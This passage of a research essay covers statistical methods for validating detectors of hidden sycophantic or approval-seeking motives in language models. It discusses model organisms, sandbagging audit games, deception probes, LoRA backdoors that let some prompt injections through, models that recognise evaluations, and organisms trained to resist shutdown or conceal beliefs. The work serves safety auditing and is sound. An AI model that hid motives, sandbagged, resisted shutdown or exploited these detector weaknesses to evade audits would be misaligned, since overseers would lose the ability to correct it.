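| 20 | 98% | 50% |
| 25 | 84% | 16% |
| 30 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 35 | 16% | 0.1% |

### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) explains that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen control. In the example above, an organism would outscore a clean model 92% of the time.

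The area covers every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, including many that no developer would accept. The first of two more invented tests always catches half of the organisms, because its questions cover the topics that trigger them, and scores the other half like clean models. The second responds weakly to every organism, and its scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads.

| | First test | Second test |
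|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | 51% | 13% |
| False-alarm rate at a 90% hit rate | 80% | 54% |

The second test has the larger area but catches only a quarter as many organisms at a 1% false-alarm rate. A developer who screens many models and can investigate only a few flags should prefer the first.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks meant to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They argued for measuring hit rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

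Studies of sycophancy and deception often report only the area under the ROC curve or overall accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a sycophantic response from its text alone, and the best had an average area of 0.70. If its scores followed normal distributions with equal spreads, it would catch only about 6% of sycophantic responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. The true figure could be quite different, and it would still apply to responses rather than models. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, also uses the area as its main measure and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. The area is reasonable for comparing how models represent lies internally, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a threshold.

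### Weighing the two errors

When a test decides whether to declare a model cured, a miss means releasing a model that still has an approval motive. A false alarm means delaying or retraining a model that doesn't have one. If p is the prior, meaning the probability before the test that the model has the motive, then:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

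At the best threshold, flagging a model and clearing it have the same expected cost. This happens at the score where

(likelihood of the score with the motive) / (likelihood without it) = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − p)/p

The left-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at that threshold. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses this rule to choose the liver stiffness at which to treat patients. For the example with average scores of 20 and 30, the rule gives these thresholds.

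| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Prior | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28.5 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 20% | 22.7 | 93% | 29% |
| 10 | 2% | 29.0 | 58% | 3.6% |

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and the prior probability of the motive is 20%, the developer should accept false alarms on nearly a third of clean models. A very low false-alarm rate is the right aim mainly when the motive is rare or each flag leads to an expensive investigation.

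Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's J. In all three rows, that threshold would be 25. It minimises expected loss only if a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm, where p is the prior. That ratio is 4 with a prior of 20% and 49 with a prior of 2%. It's better to state how bad each error is, even if the estimates are rough.

### Placing the threshold with few clean models

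Researchers with only a few clean models can't estimate the whole distribution of clean scores, but they can simply set the threshold just above the highest score among n clean models. A new clean model from the same population then scores above it with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

If the new model comes from the same population as the n clean models, each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score. The new model therefore scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), or less if ties are possible. A 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 clean models and a 1% rate requires 99. The rule works for any distribution of scores, but researchers must fix the scoring method before they score these models. It also assumes that the new model resembles the others, which is far from certain for a production model.

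Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, stress that such guarantees hold only on average over the clean sets that researchers might have drawn. A particular set may contain no high-scoring models, which would make the threshold too low. With 19 clean models, there is about a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that none falls in the top tenth of the clean population, in which case the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, researchers still need the 59 clean models calculated earlier.

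With more clean models, researchers can set the threshold below the top score. If they place it just above the second-highest of 39 scores, the average false-alarm rate is 2/40, or 5% again. The chance that the true rate exceeds 10% falls to about 9%, because the threshold depends less on a single model.

If a clean set is unrepresentative by chance, it affects every verdict that relies on it. Bates and colleagues show that using the same clean set for many verdicts can invalidate Fisher's combination test, a standard way to check whether a batch contains any abnormal cases. If the batch is three times as large as the clean set, a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 20.5% in large samples.

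The baseline can also be too narrow. In the sandbagging game described by Taylor and colleagues, the auditing team used deception probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. The team compared each model's probe scores with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations. The benign model Maple scored above this baseline, which aroused suspicion, but the difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

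The 1/(n + 1) rule controls only false alarms. In the running example, a threshold set at the highest of 19 clean scores would typically be about 29, giving a hit rate of about 56% on organisms with 20-point implants. With 99 clean models, the threshold would be nearer 32.5 and the hit rate about 31%. If that hit rate is too low, the developer needs a better test, because more clean models won't improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed implants.

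### What a flag or a pass means

The hit rate is the probability that the test flags a model that has the motive. A developer wants to know the probability that a flagged model has the motive. That probability depends on the prior probability of the motive.

If 200 of 1,000 models have the motive, a test with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 160 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800. A flagged model then has the motive with probability 160/240, or 67%. The test clears 760 models, of which 40 have the motive, so a cleared model has it with probability 5%. If only 20 of the 1,000 had the motive, the test would flag 16 of them along with 98 models without it, and a flag would be right only 14% of the time.

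The same calculation is quicker with odds. The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the positive likelihood ratio, here 0.8/0.1 = 8. A flag multiplies the odds by 8, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1. A pass multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by the specificity, which is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

Nobody knows the right prior for an approval motive in a production model. The share of organisms in a validation study can't be used as one, because the researchers chose it. Developers should therefore report what a verdict would mean under several priors. They should also watch for priors they have assumed without noticing. Taylor and colleagues report that the auditing team expected the models to be more capable than its trusted reference, and became suspicious when they weren't. One of those models, Yew, was a padded copy of the reference.

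These calculations must also use the hit rate for the implant strength that worries the developer. The table uses the earlier example detection curve, with its 5% false-alarm rate, and a prior of 20%.

| Strength of concern (points) | Hit rate | Probability of the motive after a flag | Probability of the motive after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 14% | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 11% |
| 30 | 89% | 82% | 3% |

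A pass is good evidence against a 30-point implant but almost none against a 3.3-point one, whose probability falls only from 20% to 18%. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary models. Their classifiers were generally better at recognising sycophantic responses from models that were sycophantic more often, and did little better than guessing on responses from GPT-5.6-Luna. For a model trained against sycophancy, the developer also needs the hit rate on masked organisms.

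A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer retrained and retested the model after it was flagged. Suppose the retraining never removes the motive. If each test has an independent 80% chance of flagging the model, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A developer who plans to retrain until a model passes should put organisms through the same cycle of testing and retraining and count the final verdicts.

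### The case for an inconclusive verdict

With a single threshold, a score just below it passes and a score just above it is flagged, although the evidence is almost the same. Researchers can avoid this by using two thresholds and calling scores between them inconclusive.

*Cutoff Finder*, a paper on software for choosing thresholds, describes a test of oestrogen-receptor status with two thresholds, one chosen for a sensitivity above 90% and the other for a specificity above 90%. Only 6.6% of the samples used to set the thresholds fell between them.

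In the running example, a lower threshold of 21.8 would clear only 5% of organisms with 20-point implants, and an upper threshold of 28.2 would flag only 5% of clean models.

| Verdict | Organisms | Clean models | Probability of the motive, with a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 64% | 5% | 76% |
| Inconclusive | 31% | 31% | 20% |
| Pass | 5% | 64% | 2% |

An inconclusive score is equally common in both groups here, so it leaves the probability at 20%. Counting these scores as one of the other verdicts would make that verdict less reliable without adding information.

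Developers should also label an unflagged model "inconclusive" when the test has little chance of catching an implant of the strength that concerns them. With the example detection curve, an unflagged model could be "cleared at 30 points" but "inconclusive at 3.3 points".

Researchers could abuse the inconclusive verdict to inflate the hit rate. In this example, leaving inconclusive organisms out of the total would raise the rate from 64% to 93%. Researchers should keep those organisms in the total and report the share of organisms that received each of the three verdicts. They should also decide in advance what follows an inconclusive verdict, such as a second test or a refusal to declare the model cured.

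Scoring rules can discourage auditors from admitting uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues think the auditing team in the sandbagging game probably exaggerated its estimates to reach the 90% it needed to win. In the practice game, prompting had raised only moderate suspicion of one sandbagger, a result that an inconclusive verdict would describe well.

### Separate organisms for tuning and scoring

Researchers can't fairly score a test on the organisms they used to tune it. Suppose they try ten versions of a test on the same ten organisms, and each version has a true hit rate of 50%. If the versions make independent errors, the best-scoring one will on average catch 7.4 of the original ten organisms but only five of ten new ones.

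Choosing a threshold after seeing the scores causes the same problem. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* warn that this can overstate a test's accuracy and recommend that researchers distinguish thresholds chosen in advance from exploratory ones.

AuditBench's headline results include all 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used to develop their auditing tools. Those models cover six behaviours (Defer-To-Users, Animal Welfare, Defend Objects, Secret Loyalty, Anti-AI Regulation and Hallucinates Citations) and include two of the four Defer-To-Users models. The default agent's reported success rate on document-trained models with the weaker concealment is 40.2%, which matches 90 of 224 runs across all 14 behaviours. No whole number of successes in the 128 runs on the eight behaviours not used in development would give that figure.

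The paper highlights a case where a sparse autoencoder raised the agent's success on an Anti-AI Regulation model from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. That model was one of the 12 development models on which the researchers had compared 11 values to choose the tool's filter setting. Tuning on the development models probably had a modest effect on the headline results, because the researchers used quick proxy measures rather than the agent's success, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. Still, a separate score for the 32 models with the eight behaviours not used in development would be a fairer estimate of how the tools perform on new behaviours.

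Blends of one organism also belong on the same side of the split, since a test tuned on one blend is in effect tuned on the others. To claim that a test works on new forms of sycophancy or new training recipes, researchers need to reserve whole behaviours or recipes for scoring.

The sandbagging game includes a good example of separation. The auditing team tested one method, training a model on a single correct answer, on the organisms from the practice game and on the trusted reference before using it on the final models. The method then helped the team catch Cedar. The researchers tried several other methods only after learning which models were sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues caution that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that these methods would have worked in a blind audit.

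### Combining tests

A developer with two tests can flag a model if either test does, which reduces misses, or only if both do, which reduces false alarms. How much either rule helps depends on whether the tests misclassify the same models. The hypothetical tests below each have an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate. Correlation here is between the two tests' verdicts within each group of models.

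| Rule | Hits and false alarms, no correlation | Hits and false alarms, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if either test does | 96% and 19% | 88% and 14.5% |
| Flag only if both do | 64% and 1% | 72% and 5.5% |

With a prior of 20%, two flags imply a 94% probability of the motive if the errors are independent but only 77% with the correlation, so a developer who wrongly assumed independence would be much too confident.

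*The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) gives two reasons why medical tests may be wrong about the same patients. The tests may have a similar biological basis, or they may both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. Similarly, two tests based on asking a model about its motives could both fail because of the same well-rehearsed denial, and almost any two tests will tend to miss weak implants. The paper adds that errors can also be negatively correlated, when each test detects a different subgroup of cases.

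In the sandbagging game, deception probes and transcript reading made the same error on one model but not on another. The benign model Baobab had distracting habits that set off the probes, and an AI agent that read its transcripts also judged it to be sandbagging. Agreement between the two methods would have made this false alarm look well supported. On Cedar, the probes correctly indicated deception, but nothing in the transcripts looked suspicious, and the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

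Agreement among AI judges can be weak evidence when their errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The formula for repeated runs gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes.

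Choosing judges from different developers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Tests that use different kinds of evidence, such as conversation and activations, seem more promising, though Baobab shows that they can fail together too.

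The safest approach is to fix the rule for combining the tests in advance and treat the combination as a single test. Researchers can then measure its hit and false-alarm rates on organisms and clean models without assuming how the tests' errors are correlated. This also prevents false alarms from accumulating unnoticed. If a developer runs five tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and flags a model that fails any of them, the combined rate is 23% if the errors are independent and could reach 25% if they are not. Averaging the five scores by a fixed formula and setting the threshold just above the highest average among 19 clean models would keep the expected false-alarm rate at 5%.

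Which models should get a second test depends on which error is worse. Developers often save effort by giving a second test only to models that the first one flags, but this can't catch sycophantic models that the first test missed. If the main worry is declaring a model cured when it isn't, the second test should go to the models that passed the first.

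## Whether thresholds carry over to production models

Researchers set a test's threshold on models they trained for the purpose, but developers want to apply it to production models, whose traits arose in ordinary training. The false-alarm rate carries over only if production models without an approval motive score like the clean controls, and the hit rate only if those with the motive score like the organisms.

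The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails. All its figures are invented, and the prior probability of the motive is 20%.

| Rates on production models | Probability of the motive after a flag | Probability of the motive after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| As validated: 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 67% | 5% |
| 80% hits, 30% false alarms | 40% | 7% |
| 30% hits, 10% false alarms | 43% | 16% |

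Extra false alarms make flags less reliable but hardly affect passes. A lower hit rate makes both less reliable, and here it triples the chance that a model that passes has the motive. A developer who wants to declare a model cured relies on a pass, so the hit rate matters most.

Developers can partly check the false-alarm rate by running the test on many production models. If p is the share of these models that have the motive, then:

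share flagged = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the test flags 3 of 100 production models. If at least half of the 100 lack the motive, the false-alarm rate among them is at most 6%. The same result barely constrains the hit rate, which could be 100% if only three models have the motive but is at most 6% if fifty do. Researchers can't measure the hit rate directly because they have no production models known to have the motive.

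### Why production models might score differently

Researchers make most implants by fine-tuning a finished model on examples of one trait. Ordinary training could build up a similar trait gradually from many kinds of data, which might leave a fainter trace. Nobody has compared a planted approval motive with a natural one, so the evidence is indirect. Szablewski and colleagues found that traits built into a full round of preference training were among the hardest to read. *Did you lie?* points out that lying could arise at any stage of training, and that the stage could affect how easy it is to detect.

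Production models also have a different baseline from the controls used to set thresholds. In Anthropic's sabotage audit, benign fine-tunes scored worse than production Sonnet 4.5, so a threshold set on similar controls could be too high for a production model. It could also be too low, because products often give a model information about its user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages designed to invite agreement and counted how often they failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the failure rate by 6.97 percentage points, while long analytical text unrelated to the user lowered it slightly. A clean model with a memory of its users might therefore cross a threshold that researchers set using models without that memory.

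A production model may also be more likely to suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the policy institute IAPS, reports that UK government testers found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The trend is not uniform, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found less unprompted awareness of testing in a preview of Opus 4.5 than in a Sonnet model. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

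Tests for sycophancy are especially unreliable if the model recognises them, because a model that seeks approval may avoid flattery when it predicts that the testers will dislike it. A small model organism with the same tendency might not recognise the test and would then be easier to catch, so the hit rate on organisms would overstate how often the test catches production models.

### The shortage of labelled examples

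*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers can't yet establish how reliable a deception detector is, because they lack examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

One reason is that apparent deception may be a reflex. Smith and colleagues compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. An observer could try to tell which by checking whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical.

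The model may also be playing a role. Many studies use fictional scenarios to get models to deceive. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the prompts in one honesty benchmark, it often named an AI safety researcher, an answer it seldom gave for real-world prompts. Researchers could ask model organisms and production models the same question about a sycophancy test and compare their answers.

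Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

Smith and colleagues leave sycophancy out of their argument because developers can measure it from behaviour and adjust training to reduce it. This is reasonable for flattery itself, but it doesn't cover an approval motive that survives such training, because the training will have removed the behaviour that developers would measure.

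Smith and colleagues' concerns do not all apply equally to approval motives. The difficulty of establishing what a model believes matters less, since a model can seek approval openly without saying anything it thinks is false. The concern about reflexes applies in full, because an organism trained on examples of flattery may have learned only to flatter, without any motive to win approval. Smith and colleagues doubt that fine-tuned organisms avoid this problem, as their motives are about as hard to establish as those of ordinary models. Role-play is also a concern, especially for organisms trained on documents about a fictional model, such as AuditBench's PRISM-4.

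Mislabelled organisms could bias the hit rate in either direction. A test that responds to habits might detect every organism but miss a real motive, while one that responds only to motives might miss organisms that have only a habit and so have a hit rate that understates its ability to detect motives.

Still, approval motives are probably easier to label than strategic deception. Researchers can change a model's beliefs about who is judging it and what that judge likes, then see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues did this with model organisms that were sycophantic towards different parties. If this method is used to label the models, though, it cannot also be the test under evaluation.

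### Lie detectors on prompted and trained liars

Direct evidence shows that a threshold can fail when the same broad behaviour has a different origin. *Did you lie?* first tested four detectors on 31 open models that had been instructed to lie about trivia. The models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and all four detectors did better on the more capable ones, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

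They then trained 13 organisms to conceal something, such as a belief that the user was female or a habit of deliberately doing badly at maths. They kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so that they had grounds for calling the denials lies. They also checked whether the belief affected behaviour on new tasks. For example, an organism that believed its user was female used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French.

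Three of the detectors did much worse on the organisms. Two were classifiers that read the model's activations, one while it gave its answer and the other while it replied to "did you lie?". The third used the model's probabilities of answering yes or no to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the specificity, so 0.50 is chance.

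| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | Area under ROC curve, prompted lies | Area under ROC curve, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Activations at "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers had retrained the detectors for each organism and set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, but the first detector still fell almost to chance. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.75, which means that lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, so part of the problem was where the threshold was set. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal spreads, the best threshold would raise its balanced accuracy to about 0.68. The detector that uses unrelated questions would reach only about 0.59, because it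 had lost most of its signal.

The detectors also failed for different reasons. The researchers repeated the test on models they had only instructed to hide a belief about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" detector still reached 0.85 on these models, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the organisms. The other two did poorly on the instructed models as well, which suggests that they were unsuited to this kind of secret, whether it came from instructions or fine-tuning.

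The fourth detector, an AI judge that read the model's reasoning, reached 0.82 on the organisms. This score makes the judge look better than it is, because the researchers had selected training examples with revealing reasoning. Verifying an approval motive in the same way would have the same drawback. Researchers could be more confident of the label, but only for organisms whose reasoning reveals the motive.

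The paper also found a calibration error in earlier work on the first detector. The released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, but the detector judged whole answers by their average score. Correcting this reduced the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%.

### A threshold that carried over

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found a threshold that did transfer between base models, though for a trait very different from sycophancy. Lelle trained LoRA adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Some adapters also had a backdoor that made them classify an attack as harmless if it began with a reference to a particular internet standard.

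The behavioural test adds various openings to attacks and computes a score that is high when some openings make attacks succeed unusually often. Lelle set a threshold of 0.025 using 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, then applied it unchanged to two other base models.

| Base model | Score of the clean adapter | Scores of backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.382 to 0.847 (six adapters) |
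| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.012 | 0.168 to 0.603 (three adapters) |

The old threshold classified all 11 adapters correctly, by a wide margin. But only two of them were clean, so the exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate on new base models runs from 0% to 84%.

A second test examined only the adapters' weights, measuring how much the size of the weight changes varied across each adapter. On the original model, a threshold of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ separated clean and backdoored adapters perfectly. On the 7B model, every adapter scored below 0.65 × 10⁻⁴, so the old threshold would have missed all 19 backdoored ones. A new threshold would have helped little, because the area under the ROC curve was 0.645, and none of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried had an area above 0.70. The random seed affected the scores more than the backdoor did.

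Recalibration did work when only the adapter's rank, a measure of its size, changed. The weight test still separated sycophantic adapters from clean ones perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, but with the threshold from rank 16 it missed every sycophantic adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

The behavioural threshold probably transferred because its score has a natural zero. A clean classifier is unlikely to let an attack through because of an odd opening, whatever model it is built on. Sycophancy rates vary widely between ordinary models, so they have no natural zero. A test that compares a model with itself might come closer to having one. For example, the test could vary which grader the model expects. A model indifferent to its grader should behave much the same each time, so clean models should all score near zero.

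### Limited-parameter finetuning

The retraining method of Kane and colleagues, which they call limited-parameter finetuning, comes closest to the production case because they also tried it on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, while updating only a random fraction p of its trainable parameters. An AI judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour on new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are hard for any model to learn, they divide by the score after full training:

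recovered elicitability = score with a fraction p trained / score with all parameters trained

A model already disposed to a behaviour should need less adjustment to show it openly. No model learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and every model learns the behaviour if too many are.

Of the ten prompting attacks that failed to distinguish Kane and colleagues' sycophantic Qwen3-8B organism from its control, five planted text at the start of the model's answer and five recast the model as a character other than an AI assistant. The researchers generated 100 answers per attack from each model. They then trained both models on 450 examples of open sycophancy, without the instructions that trigger it in the organism. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the organism became more sycophantic than the control. In four other pairs, the organism also came to show more of its planted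 behaviour than the control did. Those behaviours were omitting risks, leaving tasks unfinished, resisting shutdown and recommending harmful quick fixes.

A production model has no clean copy to compare it with, so Kane and colleagues also tried the method without one. They trained each of the five organisms on all five behaviours. In four organisms, the organism's own behaviour returned almost as strongly as it did after full training, while the other four behaviours did not. The exception was the organism that left tasks unfinished.

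The seven AuditBench organisms were given examples that were related to the planted behaviour but were not instances of it. The organism that invented citations, for instance, was given examples that credited work to the wrong authors. All seven still differed from the ordinary model, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters were trained. This matters for sycophancy because a developer won't know exactly what form a surviving motive would take.

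The tests on ordinary models used behaviours that other researchers had discovered. Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, whereas Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B do not. With 15% to 25% of the adapter trained, Gemma expressed as much distress as it did after full training, but the other two did not. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. A large automated search had found prompts that caused these false claims, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

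These results suggest that the underlying signal exists in ordinary models as well as organisms, but they don't show that a threshold carries over. The most useful fraction of parameters was usually 3% to 10% for the small organisms, 10% to 20% for AuditBench and 15% to 25% when comparing Gemma with other models, so a developer would have to choose it again for a new model. The method may also raise false alarms for sycophancy in particular, because a clean model with a lot of ordinary sycophancy might also relearn it quickly.

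Measuring the error rates would be feasible, at least for small models. Training each 8B organism or control took about 125 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, training the 29 organisms and 59 clean models needed for the claims discussed earlier would take about 180 GPU-hours, a third of what all the paper's experiments used.

### What each kind of organism can establish

How much a hit rate implies about production models depends on why researchers built the model organisms. *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. The last column of the table shows what each type would mean for a test.

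| Kind | How researchers make it | What a high hit rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the trait as hard as possible to find or remove | The test would catch real cases, provided they are easier |
| Natural | They alter a realistic training process and see what emerges | The test catches what that process produces |
| Constructed | They train the trait directly, by any method that works | The test catches the trait when planted in that way |

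Worst-case organisms could provide a lower limit for the hit rate on production models. A commenter on Ward's post objected that it is poor security practice to hope that an organism is harder to detect than the real case. Ward replied that researchers need good reasons to believe that it is harder.

Such reasons are hard to give because how difficult an organism is to detect depends on the test. Ward counts AuditBench's organisms as worst cases, and their training against confession does make them harder to expose by questioning. But having them continue plain text exposed many of those trained on documents. To make a worst case for a particular sycophancy test, researchers would have to train organisms to evade that test. *Did you lie?* recommends this kind of training for testing lie detectors and acknowledges that its own organisms did not receive it.

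Constructed organisms are more informative when researchers make them by several independent methods. If a test detects the implanted trait in all of them, its success is less likely to depend on a quirk of one method. The test may still fail on production models, because the methods may share a feature that ordinary training lacks, such as a sudden concentration of data about one trait.

Misses are often easier to interpret. If a test misses a model organism whose motive researchers have confirmed independently, the test has a blind spot that could well matter in production. Missing a worst-case organism is weaker evidence against a test, because real cases may be easier to detect.

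### Recalibrating on production models

The simplest way to remove any error caused by a different baseline is to set the threshold using production models instead of clean controls. A developer could score 19 production models and set the threshold just above the highest score. This would flag at most 5% of similar models on average.

However, some of the 19 production models may have the motive. In the earlier example, a threshold set on 19 clean models would typically give a hit rate of 56%. If it were set on 19 production models instead, each with an independent 20% chance of scoring like an organism, the threshold would typically rise from about 29 to about 35 and the hit rate would fall to 16%. The developer would see few flags and might wrongly conclude that the test was working well.

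A lower percentile would make the threshold less sensitive to a few production models with the motive. It wouldn't help if most production models had the motive, because the developer would then have calibrated the test to treat it as normal. Scores from clean controls are therefore still useful as a check, and a large gap between them and the production models' scores needs an explanation.

### Organisms built from the production model

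A developer can also plant the motive in the production model. The organisms then have the same size, architecture and earlier training as the model under test, which avoids the kind of failure Lelle found between base models. The developer may also avoid planting something unintended. In Lelle's study, the same backdoor data taught Qwen 1.5B to respond to the term "RFC" but taught Llama 1B to respond mainly to the ordinary word "per".

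If the production model already has an approval motive, its supposedly clean counterpart has it too, so the test may show little difference between them. A trait that researchers add at the end of training may still be easier to find than one that developed over the course of training.

Research on where sycophancy comes from can help developers choose a more realistic recipe. In the three model families that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, and supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. In every family, the four datasets that most strongly activated the researchers' sycophancy direction were fine-tuning datasets. Later stages can still matter, since OLMo's tendency to echo users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during a final stage of reinforcement learning.

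Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found only a weak tendency to favour agreement in human preference data. In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge, instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them.

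The most realistic way to implant sycophancy is therefore probably to spread a small share of agreeable answers through the supervised fine-tuning data, then run the usual later training stages. Training only on preference pairs, or on a concentrated set of flattering conversations at the end, seems less realistic. This conclusion is tentative for large commercial models, because Yang and colleagues studied models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training.

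The best way to train an approval motive into a model may be different. Imitating agreeable answers could teach the model only a habit, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for whatever the judge approves of. Developers who worry about the motive should therefore also make organisms by reinforcement learning with a judge that favours supportive answers, and check whether the model adapts when the judge's preferences change.

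### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers occasionally release a model that is plainly too sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. Such a release is a known positive in which nobody planted the sycophancy. The version before the update is a natural comparison, much like an organism's clean twin.

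OpenAI could run a behavioural test on both versions and see whether the score rises. Outside researchers don't have the weights, so they can't run activation-based tests on either version, but they could run them on open models with high sycophancy rates. If a test flagged the withdrawn update, that single case would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for its hit rate on such releases.

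The update is much less useful for checking a test of motive. Its flattery could have come from an approval motive or from habit, so a test that passes it might be correct. A flag might only be a response to obvious flattery, which a model trained against sycophancy would not show. Researchers should therefore leave such releases out of both error rates for the motive and report them separately, as they would a supposedly cured organism.

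### Reporting a range

No remedy establishes the hit rate on production models, so developers should report a range and state the assumptions behind each figure. As an invented example, suppose a test catches 85% of masked organisms made with the easiest recipe and 40% of those made with the hardest, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows what a pass would mean with a prior of 20%.

| Assumption about production models with the motive | Hit rate | Probability of the motive after a pass |
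|---|---|---|
| They resemble the easiest organisms | 85% | 4% |
| They resemble the hardest organisms | 40% | 14% |
| The test can't distinguish them from clean models | 5% | 20% |

Each hit rate also needs its own interval that reflects the number of organisms tested. But even a precisely measured hit rate of 40% would not be a lower limit for production models, because they might be harder to catch than any organism in the study. Only the last row doesn't depend on the organisms resembling production models, and in that row the pass provides no evidence.

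*Did you lie?* sketches a similar argument about a model's beliefs that combines a measured miss rate with explicit assumptions about how well that rate transfers. A developer could argue the same way about an approval motive by stating the result on organisms, the evidence that the organisms resemble the production model, and the lowest hit rate at which a pass would still justify release. If release would be safe only with a hit rate above 60%, the test in this example could not justify it, because one recipe already lowers the rate to 40%.
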